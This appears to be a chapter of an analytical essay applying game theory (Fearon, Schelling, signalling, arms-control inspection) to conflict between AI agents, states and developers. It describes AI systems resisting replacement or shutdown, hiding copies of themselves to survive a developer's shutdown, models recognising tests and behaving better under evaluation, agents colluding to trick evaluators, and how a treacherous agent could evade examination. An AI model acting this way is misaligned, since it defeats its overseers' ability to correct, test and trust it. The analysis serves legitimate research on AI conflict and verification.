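When the advantage of striking first is smaller, some settlements remain stable, but either side can still be led to attack by fear that the other will. In the table, the two sides are assumed to split the prize equally and to have even odds of winning if both attack at once.

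| First mover's chance of winning | Value of striking first | Shares that would stop a side from attacking a peaceful rival | How likely the other side's attack must be before striking first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 or more | Striking first is never better |
| 52% | 42 | 42 or more | Over 80% |
| 55% | 45 | 45 or more | Over 50% |
| 60% | 50 | 50 or more | Any risk at all |
| 70% | 60 | 60 or more, which both cannot have | No fear needed |

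If the first mover's chance of winning is between 50 and 60 per cent, the two sides face the situation Schelling described, and whether they attack depends on how much each fears the other. Above 60 per cent, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and would attack even if neither feared the other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's explanations to states racing to build superintelligence, also identifies commitment problems as the greater danger.

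### Does AI favour the first blow?

**Storing copies in many places helps an agent survive a first strike.** If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of twenty copies of an agent's parameters, it will find them all only 12 per cent of the time. Wohlstetter doubted that spreading bombers over more bases would protect them for long, because a new base cost the defender much more than one extra weapon cost the attacker. Another copy of a file, however, costs almost nothing. But copies that run on the same software may share a flaw that lets an attacker into all of them. Hidden copies would matter most in a conflict between an agent and its developer, because switching off the machines the developer knows about would no longer end the conflict.

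**Dependence on data centres and power favours the first mover.** A stored copy of a model cannot be used to retaliate until somebody runs it, and running a powerful model on a large scale takes chips and electricity in buildings that are hard to hide or move. If two agents rely on such buildings, each could destroy the other's means of retaliation by striking first, as could two air forces with all their bombers on the ground. Governments are less exposed because they may still have submarines to retaliate with after losing their data centres. An agent that fights people has a particular reason to hold back if people run the power stations it needs, since wrecking the electricity supply would disable the agent too.

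**Fast cyber attacks also favour the first mover.** They leave the victim little time to disconnect or move its systems. A government that fears such an attack may automate its response, which again raises the problem of false alarms, with even less time to catch them. A government with secret access to a rival's network also has a reason to use it early, because the access disappears once the rival fixes the flaw that allows it. But a fast attack gains little if it cannot reach the weapons the victim would use to retaliate.

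**Doubtful attribution mostly helps the attacker.** With the payoffs for Chicken used earlier, a retaliation risk of just over 9 per cent is enough to deter. A victim that would certainly retaliate against an identified attacker, but can identify one only 5 per cent of the time, therefore poses too weak a threat. A third party could also start a war between two others through an act whose author is unclear. Schelling credited this idea to the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns. Stolen models would make this easier, because a victim could know which model carried out an attack without knowing who was running it.

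**Uncertainty about capabilities can discourage a first strike or encourage one.** An attacker that does not understand its rival's defences cannot be confident of disarming it, which helps the defender. But a side that suspects its rival has found a way to disarm it has more reason to strike first. Wohlstetter warned defenders not to take comfort from their own uncertainty, because an attacker knows its own weapons and can strike when it knows most about the defender's. An attacker that relies on a new AI model has less of this advantage, because even the model's developers may not know what it can do.

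### Attack or ignore

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses a simple game to describe conflict between people and an AGI. Each side can either attack, trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Each cell gives the payoff to people first.

| | AGI attacks | AGI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
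| **People ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law puts humans and AGIs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an AGI would be its developer's property. For example, a developer whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system would then have reason to resist, and its resistance would give the developer and the government more reason to shut it down. Legal penalties could not deter the system, since it would already expect to be shut down.

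The paper argues that giving the AGI a right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either. People could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems became more capable, and it would benefit one side only at the other's expense. The paper instead proposes rights that companies already have, which are to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty, because after a successful attack there would be nobody left to sue. But they could make many small trades, such as exchanging computing power for a cure for a disease. Each trade would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future trade.

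If future trade is worth more than 2,000 to each side, peace is worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, so neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so trade turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which fear can cause a war. If trade is worth 3,000, a side does better to attack when it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth 11,000, that threshold rises to 90 per cent.

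Much therefore depends on whether people will still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could benefit both sides for longer than many expect, because even AGIs that were better at every task might gain by leaving some tasks to people and concentrating on others. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not remove the danger and that AGIs might also need legal duties.

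One objection is that the game is too simple, because people already rely on AI systems for much of their work and a successful attack on an AGI might be worth much less than 5,000 to them. But this does not prevent conflict if the AGI does not also depend on people. Suppose a successful attack is worth only 2,500 to people. They would then prefer peace with a peaceful AGI, but the AGI would still do better by attacking, and since people know this, they would attack too.

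People are also not a single player. A developer might want to shut down an AGI that its customers want to trade with, and a government might fear both. An AGI that trusted its customers could still expect an attack from its owner. Each side also has choices besides attacking and ignoring the other. It could limit the other's power without destroying it, or negotiate first. The game identifies a reason for conflict, but its numbers are illustrative and can't be used to estimate how likely a war is.

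### Language models with a choice to attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how language models behave in a similar game. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. Chupilkin told the agents how the outcomes ranked but gave no numerical payoffs. The best outcome is attacking an agent that does nothing, followed by peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the agents were told only that the number of periods was unknown.

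He then changed one condition at a time, adding a third agent, telling two agents there would be exactly ten periods, or letting two agents send nonbinding public messages. Four models each played every version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 65 |
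| Three agents | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 81.3 |
| Two agents told the length | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two agents with messages | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 42.5 |

Most wars began in the first period: 51 of 52 in the basic version, and 60 of 80 when agents knew the length of the game. Many of the agents who knew the length reasoned backwards from the last period, when there is no future peace left to protect, and concluded that they should attack immediately. With three agents, 51 of the 65 wars involved more than one attacker. When agents could send messages, 27 of the 34 wars had only one attacker, so communication seems to have prevented mutual attacks better than one-sided ones. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance to rule out surprise.

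Differences between models are as striking as differences between conditions. Before attacking, GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", while Sonnet saw peaceful play as a way to establish cooperation. The instructions may have allowed both readings, because they ranked the outcomes of a period without explaining whether payoffs from peaceful periods add up. If they don't add up, attacking at once is the better choice. The game also ranks a successful attack above peace, so it does not address Schelling's question of whether players who prefer peace attack out of fear.

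Chupilkin's test shows that a few words about the number of players or the length of a game can change how often the same model attacks. Chupilkin warned that the results are not evidence of how states would behave, and that other wordings might change the size of the effects. The results also do not show how a model would act if an attack had real consequences. The test leaves out almost everything that other researchers include when they simulate nuclear crises with language models.

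### Rivals nobody has seen

A third agent made the language models more likely to attack, even though they knew it was there. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) considers an agent that has found one other and cannot know who else is nearby. The title refers to the "dark forest", an idea from Liu Cixin's science fiction that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects. Dam's agent can strike the other, collaborate with it or do neither, and it wants to survive for as long as possible. Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of this choice, ten of which assumed that the agent knew all the players.

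Dam asked when the choice that is best with no unseen agents remains best if there might be some. In one example, the other agent is known to attack at every later step. Over the first step and two later ones, an agent that strikes it is alive at the start of 2.63 steps on average, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking looks clearly better. Dam proved that striking stays better whatever else the agent believes only if the agent thinks there is at most a 44.5 per cent chance that someone unseen will act. This limit falls to 39.8 per cent with six later steps instead of two, and to 3.9 per cent with 200.

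The limit is low because an unseen agent could punish one choice and reward another, for example by attacking anyone who strikes first and helping anyone who does not, or the reverse. If the agent makes no assumptions about unseen agents, the limit is below one half for all three choices. It can be much higher for collaboration if the agent fully understands the agent it has found and assumes that nobody unseen will help it.

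A strike can also protect the striker by drawing a weak attack that diverts a stronger one. Suppose a strong, unseen agent is about to attack, and striking reveals the striker's position to a weaker agent, which attacks first and probably fails. The strong agent now has less reason to expect that its target will still be there, so it uses its only attack elsewhere. In Dam's example, the agent is alive at the start of an average of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it neither strikes nor reveals its position.

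Dam does not recommend a course of action. When the probability is above the limit, some possible belief about unseen agents would favour another choice, but that does not make striking first a mistake. An agent with good evidence about who else is present could reasonably strike, or hold back, at much higher probabilities. The model also leaves out bargaining, so the agents cannot offer each other a settlement.

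The limit is higher when replies take longer. With six later steps, it is 39.8 per cent if an unseen agent could reply at the next step and 76.8 per cent if a reply takes five steps. Replies between distant civilisations might take centuries, but agents on the same computer network could reply almost at once. An argument for striking first that considers only the known rival is therefore weaker for artificial agents than for the civilisations in Liu's novel.

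## Costly signals, audience costs and reputation

Fear of attack would cause fewer wars if each side could show the other what it intended. Denying plans to attack rarely helps, because a government that has such plans will also deny them, just as a weak state will claim to be strong. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because someone with different intentions would not find it worth the cost.

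### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for a government to send a costly signal. It can sink costs, by spending money it will not get back whatever happens, or tie its hands, by arranging to face a penalty only if it fails to follow through.

Suppose a rival might seize an island from A. The rival does not know whether A is resolved (would fight for the island) or unresolved (would give it up). It will leave the island alone only if it expects A to fight.

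| | A keeps the island in peace | A fights for the island | A gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resolved** | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| **Unresolved** | 30 | −20 | 0 |

A could spend 35 on a military parade. If this convinces the rival, a resolved A ends up with 25, more than the 20 it would get by fighting. An unresolved A would end up with −5, so it would rather lose the island. The rival can therefore infer from the parade that A is resolved. Spending only 10 would not show that A is resolved, because both types would gain by it.

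A could instead tie its hands by publicly promising to defend the island, so that its leader would lose 25 in domestic support by giving it up. A resolved A loses nothing by promising, since it would fight anyway. An unresolved A would now lose 25 by giving up the island and 20 by fighting, so it would fight too. The promise changes what an unresolved A would do without revealing which type A is. Martin (2010) noted in *International Institutions* that scholars had often confused signalling with commitment before Fearon separated them.

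In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, meaning they never incur or create a cost and then back down when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. In the example, a resolved A keeps 60 after the oath and 25 after the parade. But if the rival attacks despite the oath, an unresolved A fights for an island it would rather have given up.

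Measures such as mobilising troops often cost money immediately and also improve the chance of winning. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* models such moves and finds that bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium, so even rational observers cannot take a mobilisation as proof of resolve.

An artificial agent could sink costs by wasting money or computing time, but observers would need to know how much it minded the loss. The parade is informative only because the rival knows that an unresolved A would not pay more than 30. That limit would be hard to estimate for an agent with unfamiliar goals.

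### Do voters punish bluffs?

The domestic penalty in the island example is an audience cost, which a leader suffers for making a public threat and then backing down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a test of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and audience costs rise as the public confrontation continues.

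Suppose each of two leaders would lose 20 by going to war, and that audience costs rise by 5 a week for an elected leader and by 1 a week for a dictator. After four weeks, the elected leader would lose as much by backing down as by fighting. The dictator would not reach that point for twenty weeks. He can foresee that the elected leader will soon be unable to back down, so he gives way. Fearon concluded that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly. The danger in his model is that both sides may become unable to back down before either learns how determined the other is.

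In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 and found hardly any evidence of them. Leaders usually avoid threats that would trap them. They warn vaguely of "grave consequences", which leaves them room to retreat. Voters also care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches an earlier threat.

The clearest case was the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along the canal, and threatened to use whatever force was necessary. Egypt refused. The two governments bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then withdrew under American financial pressure. If audience costs were important, voters should have punished both prime ministers. But 53 per cent of British respondents approved of Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis just after the ceasefire.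 His party increased its majority at the next election, although he had by then resigned because of ill health. Satisfaction with the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29 to 39 per cent between July 1956 and the following March. Most voters in both countries had not wanted a war.

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did not reason as the theory requires either, because British democracy made the threat less credible to him. His adviser recalled that films of an anti-war rally in London persuaded Nasser to cancel his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war.

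Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who would be severely punished for bluffing don't bluff, so historians will seldom see anyone punished for it. Snyder and Borghard partly accepted this, but pointed out that some leaders do fail to carry out threats, and that researchers can examine the consequences. Survey experiments give the theory more support. The political scientist Michael Tomz found that respondents disapproved of a hypothetical leader who made a threat and dropped it, even after he took their views on policy into account. Snyder and Borghard suspected that such a survey draws more attention to the broken threat than news coverage would. In another experiment, disapproval shrank greatly when the president could say that new information had changed his mind.

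The historian Marc Trachtenberg was similarly sceptical in 2012. According to the course notes *Audience costs (Week 7)*, he examined great-power crises that involved a democracy and ended without war, and asked whether the opponent understood that the democracy's leaders would find it hard to back down. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev replied that Trachtenberg was partly attacking a claim that is not part of the theory, which leaves open which kinds of government can create audience costs. This defence preserves the mechanism but gives up the conclusion about democracies that had made the theory famous.

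*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimated the size of audience costs in each country and found that they depend on press freedom as well as the type of government. It fitted a model of escalation that already includes audience costs, so its results are better evidence about where these costs are large than about whether they exist.

### What could replace the public?

An artificial agent has no voters to punish it for breaking its word, so unless it can bind itself through its code, it needs to face some other penalty for doing so.

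An agent's developer could retrain it, but this would deter the agent only if it wanted to keep its present goals. Developers are also likely to resemble the voters of 1956. A developer would probably be relieved if its agent made a reckless threat and then dropped it, and might do nothing if the agent broke a promise profitably. A regulator with no share in the profits would be stricter, but a fine would fall on the developer and affect the agent only if the developer then retrained it.

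A deposit that an agent forfeits if it breaks its word can hold the agent to it even if no one would disapprove. In Clifton's threat game, carrying out a threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 2. If the threatener would lose a deposit worth 3 by backing down, it does better to carry out the threat. A deposit can also secure a promise. An agent that would gain 5 by breaking a promise will keep it if it would forfeit 6. The holder of the deposit has to judge whether the agent kept its word, and must resist bribes of the kind that undid the house buyer's bet. The agent must also value what it has deposited and be unable to take it back.

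Logging promises in public creates no penalty, but it makes a breach harder to deny. Leaders who made vague threats could claim that an opponent's action was not the kind they had warned against, and a log with exact terms would remove that excuse. Publicity can also do harm. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) modelled two groups whose members meet in a Stag Hunt and can send a reassuring message at a cost. If the cost is too low, hostile groups send the message as well, and if it is too high, nobody does. At costs in between, private messages make conflict less likely to begin. If messages can leak, a visible success can lead to permanent peace and a visible failure to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore favoured private channels unless the audience can agree to forgive after one success.

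Other agents could refuse to deal with one that broke its word. If the agent gained 5 from the breach and lost 1 from each later refusal, six refusals would be enough to deter it. But this would work only if the agent expected those refusals, the others could recognise it, and each of them gave up trade that it might prefer to keep. An agent close to overwhelming power, or about to be shut down, would have little to lose.

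Only the deposit ties the agent's hands without relying on an audience to act. In disputes between states that use AI, leaders still answer to their publics, but a leader could blame an unfulfilled threat on the AI system that issued it. The experiment about new information suggests that voters might accept this excuse.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions such as anger can also guarantee threats, without any outside penalty. An angry person punishes the target even when doing so harms them both, so a target that can see the anger is real gives in, and the threat never has to be carried out. Clifton noted that AI systems lack such signs of real anger. A language model can write a furious message whenever that would help it, so the message doesn't prove that the anger is real. An agent with the desire for revenge that Omohundro suggested would carry out its threats,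 but rivals would need another way to learn of that desire, such as inspecting the agent.

### Who holds a reputation?

An audience cost is the penalty for breaking a particular threat, whereas a reputation is what observers infer about future conduct from past conduct. Schelling thought a country's commitments were interdependent, so if it abandoned one, its rivals would doubt the others. A country can damage its reputation even without making a threat, since, as Schelling remarked, anyone who publicly declines an invitation to play chicken has already played and lost face.

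Jonathan Mercer disputed this in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), arguing that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by the other side's character and behaviour they welcome by its circumstances. When a rival backs down, its opponents are pleased, so they attribute the retreat to the situation rather than to weakness. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how leaders judged their opponents in crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War. He found that they looked at the opponent's current power and interests, not at whether it had kept its word before. British newspapers worried about national prestige weeks before the Suez ultimatum, which shows that people care about their country's reputation, but not that rivals act on it.

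Past conduct may matter more for artificial agents than for states. A government can see roughly what a neighbouring state has at stake, but an agent's interests may be so unclear that its record is the best evidence available.

An AI model can quickly build a record of keeping its promises because it can be copied. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be reliable, and keep every promise, or unreliable, and keep half of them at random. After five kept promises, the observer should be 97 per cent sure that the model is reliable. A government might need decades to build such a record, but many copies of one model could do it in minutes, because each copy's conduct is evidence about all of them. One broken promise would also prove that every copy was unreliable. The inference is weaker if the copies have different instructions, since an owner can tell one copy to be honest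 and another to cheat.

Whether the copies then protect their shared reputation depends on what they value. Suppose one copy can gain 5 by breaking a promise, but each of 1,000 copies then loses 1 because others trust it less. If all the copies serve the same goal, breaking the promise gains 5 for that goal and loses 1,000. If each copy cares only about its own task, the copy that breaks the promise has a net gain of 4, while the other 999 lose 1 each.

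If the observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an update has changed the model enough to make its record irrelevant, confidence in the new version falls from 97 to 83 per cent. For a model trained afresh, confidence returns to 50 per cent. A model that expects to be replaced resembles a leader in a final term, who, as Snyder and Borghard observed, may not care about being punished for an empty threat.

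A developer lasts longer than its models, so it may be better able to hold a reputation. A company that wants customers to trust its next model has a reason to correct the current one. The model's conduct then matters mainly as evidence about its developer, and observers could infer little from it about a stolen copy that someone else had retrained.

### Demonstrating restraint

A reputation for restraint may count for little when a state is about to become much stronger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asked how the United States could reassure rivals who feared that AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely through every form of power. They were not certain that such an advantage was possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might start a preventive war anyway.

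They inverted Fearon's 1997 model, in which a defender signals that it is willing to fight. In their model, state A signals that it will not "trample" state B, meaning use an advantage it expects to gain to threaten B's survival. Only A knows whether it is restrained, and would gain nothing by trampling B, or aggressive, and would gain a great deal. A chooses a signal, and B sees it and either starts a preventive war or waits. If B waits, A obtains the advantage and decides whether to trample B.

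Sunk costs worked in the island example because a resolved defender had more to gain from being believed, but here an aggressive A has more to gain. Suppose war would cost each side 20, and trampling B would be worth 50 to an aggressive A and cost B 100. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive A would pay up to 70, because it would also get the chance to trample B. An aggressive A will therefore match anything a restrained A would spend, so A's spending cannot show B that it is restrained. Costs that A must pay later, whatever it does, fail for the same reason.

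Tying hands can work if A would lose at least 50 by trampling B, because even an aggressive A then holds back. Both types of A accept the penalty, so B never learns which type it faces, but it has no reason to attack. In Patell and Guest's model, the two types choose different signals only if an aggressive A considers leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as war. An aggressive A then refuses a sufficiently large penalty, and B attacks it.

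The penalty for breaking a promise has to be enormous, and it must still matter after A has become far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments could do little to punish a state that dominated them.

They also describe a type shift problem, in which a restrained government becomes aggressive or is replaced by one that is. With the figures above, B would attack if it thought the chance of such a shift was more than 20 per cent. Their calculation assumes that a government that turned aggressive would trample B. But a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government would stop this one too, so the problem arises only if the penalty is too small to stop the government that eventually faces it.

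Patell and Guest saw more promise in costly signals whose cost a state pays in advance and recovers by showing restraint. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival, so an aggressive US government would have to strike the host and the rival at once. The same problem of scale remains, and they thought the United States very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. They were equally cautious about weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and about systems that would automatically disable American assets after a first strike.

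For the near future, they proposed combining weaker measures:

- regular diplomacy with rivals
- respect for other countries' sovereignty in model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave
- officials with a record of restraint
- fuller reports to Congress on secret weapons programmes that draw on AI
- a duty to consult Congress before using force

Such a law might not cover an AI-enabled first strike if it were worded like a 2014 bill, which applied to combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might involve no troops and end sooner. Snyder and Borghard's findings also give a reason not to rely on domestic anger, since Congress might object to an attack because it thought the attack unwise, but not just because it broke a promise.

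Patell and Guest also considered building restraint into AI systems, so that they would refuse to help trample another country. Each system would also have to refuse to help build any successor without this restriction, or the restraint would be worth little. Such a rule would carry a promise from one version to the next, which a record of good conduct cannot do. But it would be very hard to build, it could stop people from correcting a system's goals, and someone could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

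Weaker measures may be enough if B is uncertain. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that A would then gain it, and a 60 per cent chance that A would then use it to trample B. B's overall risk of being trampled is about 22 per cent, just above the 20 per cent at which B attacks. If signals lower B's estimate that A would use the advantage this way to 50 per cent, the risk falls to 18 per cent and B waits. But Patell and Guest warned that new rules for AI weapons might also suggest that the United States expects to have such weapons soon. If the same signals raised B's estimate that a decisive advantage is possible from 60 to 70 per cent, the risk would rise to 21 per cent and B would attack.

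## Inspecting capabilities and inspecting intentions

Patell and Guest's problem would disappear if a rival could observe directly whether a government was restrained or aggressive. Cold War governments never found a way to do this. They learned to monitor each other's weapons instead, and they could agree only on limits they could check.

### Counting launchers

SALT I, the American–Soviet agreement of 1972, limited launchers for long-range missiles, which satellites could photograph. Similar talks had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that satellites had since improved enough for each side to check the other without its help. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies, for much the same reason. A battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch, whereas a factory that made airliners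 could switch to bombers.

Some limits did not depend on a treaty. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005; first published in 1960) describes traffic rules for patrolling bombers that both sides followed without writing them down. Both had also stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement or any right to inspect. Schelling thought both had probably kept to this, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to hide, because each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. He also expected every method of checking to run into problems. Between two test-ban conferences, someone had found a way to make tests harder to detect, and he thought negotiators should be prepared for this to happen again.

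Inspecting capabilities didn't show what leaders meant to do, and Schelling doubted that either side could prove its good faith by anything it did in the short run. Coe and Vaynman explained why arms control could work anyway. If one side will detect and respond to any cheating at once, it doesn't matter whether the other side is greedy or only frightened, so inspecting capabilities could substitute for inspecting intentions.

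### Why defensive weapons cause alarm

States needed to inspect capabilities as a substitute for inspecting intentions because of the security dilemma. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes this dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. The dilemma depends on hidden intentions, because a government that could see that its neighbour only wanted to be left alone would not worry about the neighbour's new missiles.

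Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is aggressive. An aggressive rival would buy new missiles 90 per cent of the time, and a peaceful but nervous one 60 per cent of the time. If the rival buys missiles, the government's estimate rises to 27 per cent. The government is now more afraid, although the rival is probably peaceful, and if it buys missiles in reply, the rival will reason the same way.

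Jervis argued that the security dilemma is less severe when defence is easier than attack, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If a peaceful state would buy a purely offensive weapon just 5 per cent of the time, seeing a rival buy one would raise the estimated probability that the rival is aggressive from 20 to 82 per cent. If the rival instead bought only fortifications, which an aggressive state would do 10 per cent of the time and a peaceful one 60 per cent, the estimate would fall from 20 to 4 per cent.

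Schelling doubted that many weapons could be sorted like this. A satellite that gives warning of an attack can also find targets for one, and experts had changed their minds within a few years about whether large missiles favoured the side that struck first. AI is at least as hard to sort. A system that finds flaws in software can repair its owner's networks or break into someone else's, and an observer may not know which it will do until it is used.

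### What an inspector takes home

Coe and Vaynman found that governments rarely open their bases to inspection because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement may also show the inspector how to defeat that state.

Suppose A and B share a prize of 100 equally, and war is worth 40 to each. B has promised not to build a new weapon. Building it would gain B 40 if A missed it and cost B 20 if A caught it, so B will keep the promise only if the chance of detection is at least two thirds. Suppose also that inspections certain to catch B would raise the value of war to A by 30, and that weaker inspections would raise it in proportion to their chance of detection. A would then rather attack than keep the agreement once that chance passed one third, so no level of inspection would both stop B from building the weapon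 and keep A from attacking.

This problem has several possible solutions. If A's satellites gave it a 70 per cent chance of detecting cheating, B would not have to admit inspectors. A looser limit would make cheating less tempting, because one more weapon matters less to a state that may keep a hundred. If cheating gained B only 5, a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Inspections could also reveal less. If even the most thorough inspection raised the value of war to A by only 12, A would keep the agreement as long as the chance of detection was no higher than 83 per cent.

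American and Soviet negotiators took this last approach in the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The new plan gave inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor at the exit showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles.

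Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, so inspections that could have cleared him might also have helped his enemies kill him. American officials could not see his intentions, and they took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

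States can end inspections they have agreed to. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the 1987 treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, have been abandoned, and that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023.

### Agents that open themselves

Artificial agents might escape both limits. In a 2022 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggested that AGIs could let rivals examine copies of them until the rivals understood what the originals had committed to. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, copies of both agents could examine each other and report only the information needed for a bargain, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme for conditional disclosure.

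The sensor at the missile factory did something similar, but it reported on a weapon. An intermediary between agents could report on an intention, such as an agent's willingness to keep the peace for a 40 per cent share, without describing that agent's defences. In the example above, inspection would then no longer raise the value of war to A, and any chance of detection above two thirds would be enough. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when inspection reveals nothing useful, no matter how quickly one side could arm or how slowly the other could respond. A perfectly transparent agent would fit this best case.

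DiGiovanni and Clifton described an upper limit on cooperation and wrote that current systems lack such abilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also stated that mutual transparency has yet to find practical applications. Whether more capable agents could achieve it depends on several questions a rival would have to answer before relying on what it saw.

### Is the copy the agent that will act?

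An agent might give its rival a well-behaved decoy to inspect. Cryptography gives some protection. The agent can publish a hash of the model file, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and the rival can check that the file it examined has that hash. A match identifies the file but doesn't show that the agent has no other version. Arms inspectors also had to worry about hidden missiles, but missiles are expensive and bulky, while a second model needs only disk space until someone runs it.

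The behaviour of a current language-model agent depends on its owner's instructions, the tools it can use and the records it keeps of earlier work, as well as on its parameters. An examiner who received only the parameters would not know what the agent had been told to do.

The examination could instead take place on the machine the agent acts through, perhaps with a third party running it. The rival would then know which program it was dealing with, but not whether the owner had others.

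### Can anyone predict its behaviour from its parameters?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well people can find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams looked for anything worrying. Three teams had the parameters and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and did not find it.

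This is good evidence that looking inside a model helps. But the successful teams also had the training data, which a rival would be reluctant to hand over, and nobody had designed the model to defeat a hostile inspection. A developer who tried to do so might succeed. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain simple models can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for different behaviour) that no computationally efficient test can find, even with access to all the parameters.

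*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AI agents may find each other hard to read because, unlike people, separately trained systems have no shared evolutionary history that adapted them for dealing with one another. Access to a system's internals may not be enough to understand it. Biologists, for example, have mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of a small worm and still understand little of how it works. The post allows that later systems might redesign themselves to be legible, since rivals would trade more readily with them. Agents would then find it harder to prove their intentions when they first became powerful than later on. Even an inspection of a legible agent could miss something the agent had already changed in its surroundings.

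Examiners can also run the copy and see what it does. If an agent behaves well in 3,000 randomly chosen crises, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one such crisis in a thousand. That result gives no protection against a rare trigger, and it holds only if the agent treats the tests like real crises.

### Does it behave the same under examination?

A language model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test, whereas a missile's range stays the same when an inspector measures it. Models are getting good at recognising tests. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent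 for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated. Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic in January 2026 and saw no flagrant misconduct. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could conclude little without much more work. Duclaux and colleagues point to reports on the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to these reports, agents under evaluation worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

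Access to a model's parameters offers a partial remedy. Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more in some tests. If these are the right patterns, suppressing them lets an examiner see something closer to the model's ordinary behaviour.

Running many tests also helps, up to a point. Suppose a treacherous agent recognises 80 per cent of tests and betrays its rival in a tenth of the situations it takes to be real. It would then fail 2 per cent of its tests and have less than a 2 per cent chance of passing 200 in a row. But a more careful agent might betray its rival only when it was certain the situation was real, for instance after receiving a message with a digital signature that no examiner could forge. No number of tests would expose such an agent. The examiner's best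 hope is to keep the agent permanently unsure whether a situation is real, so that it has to behave well in case it is being tested.

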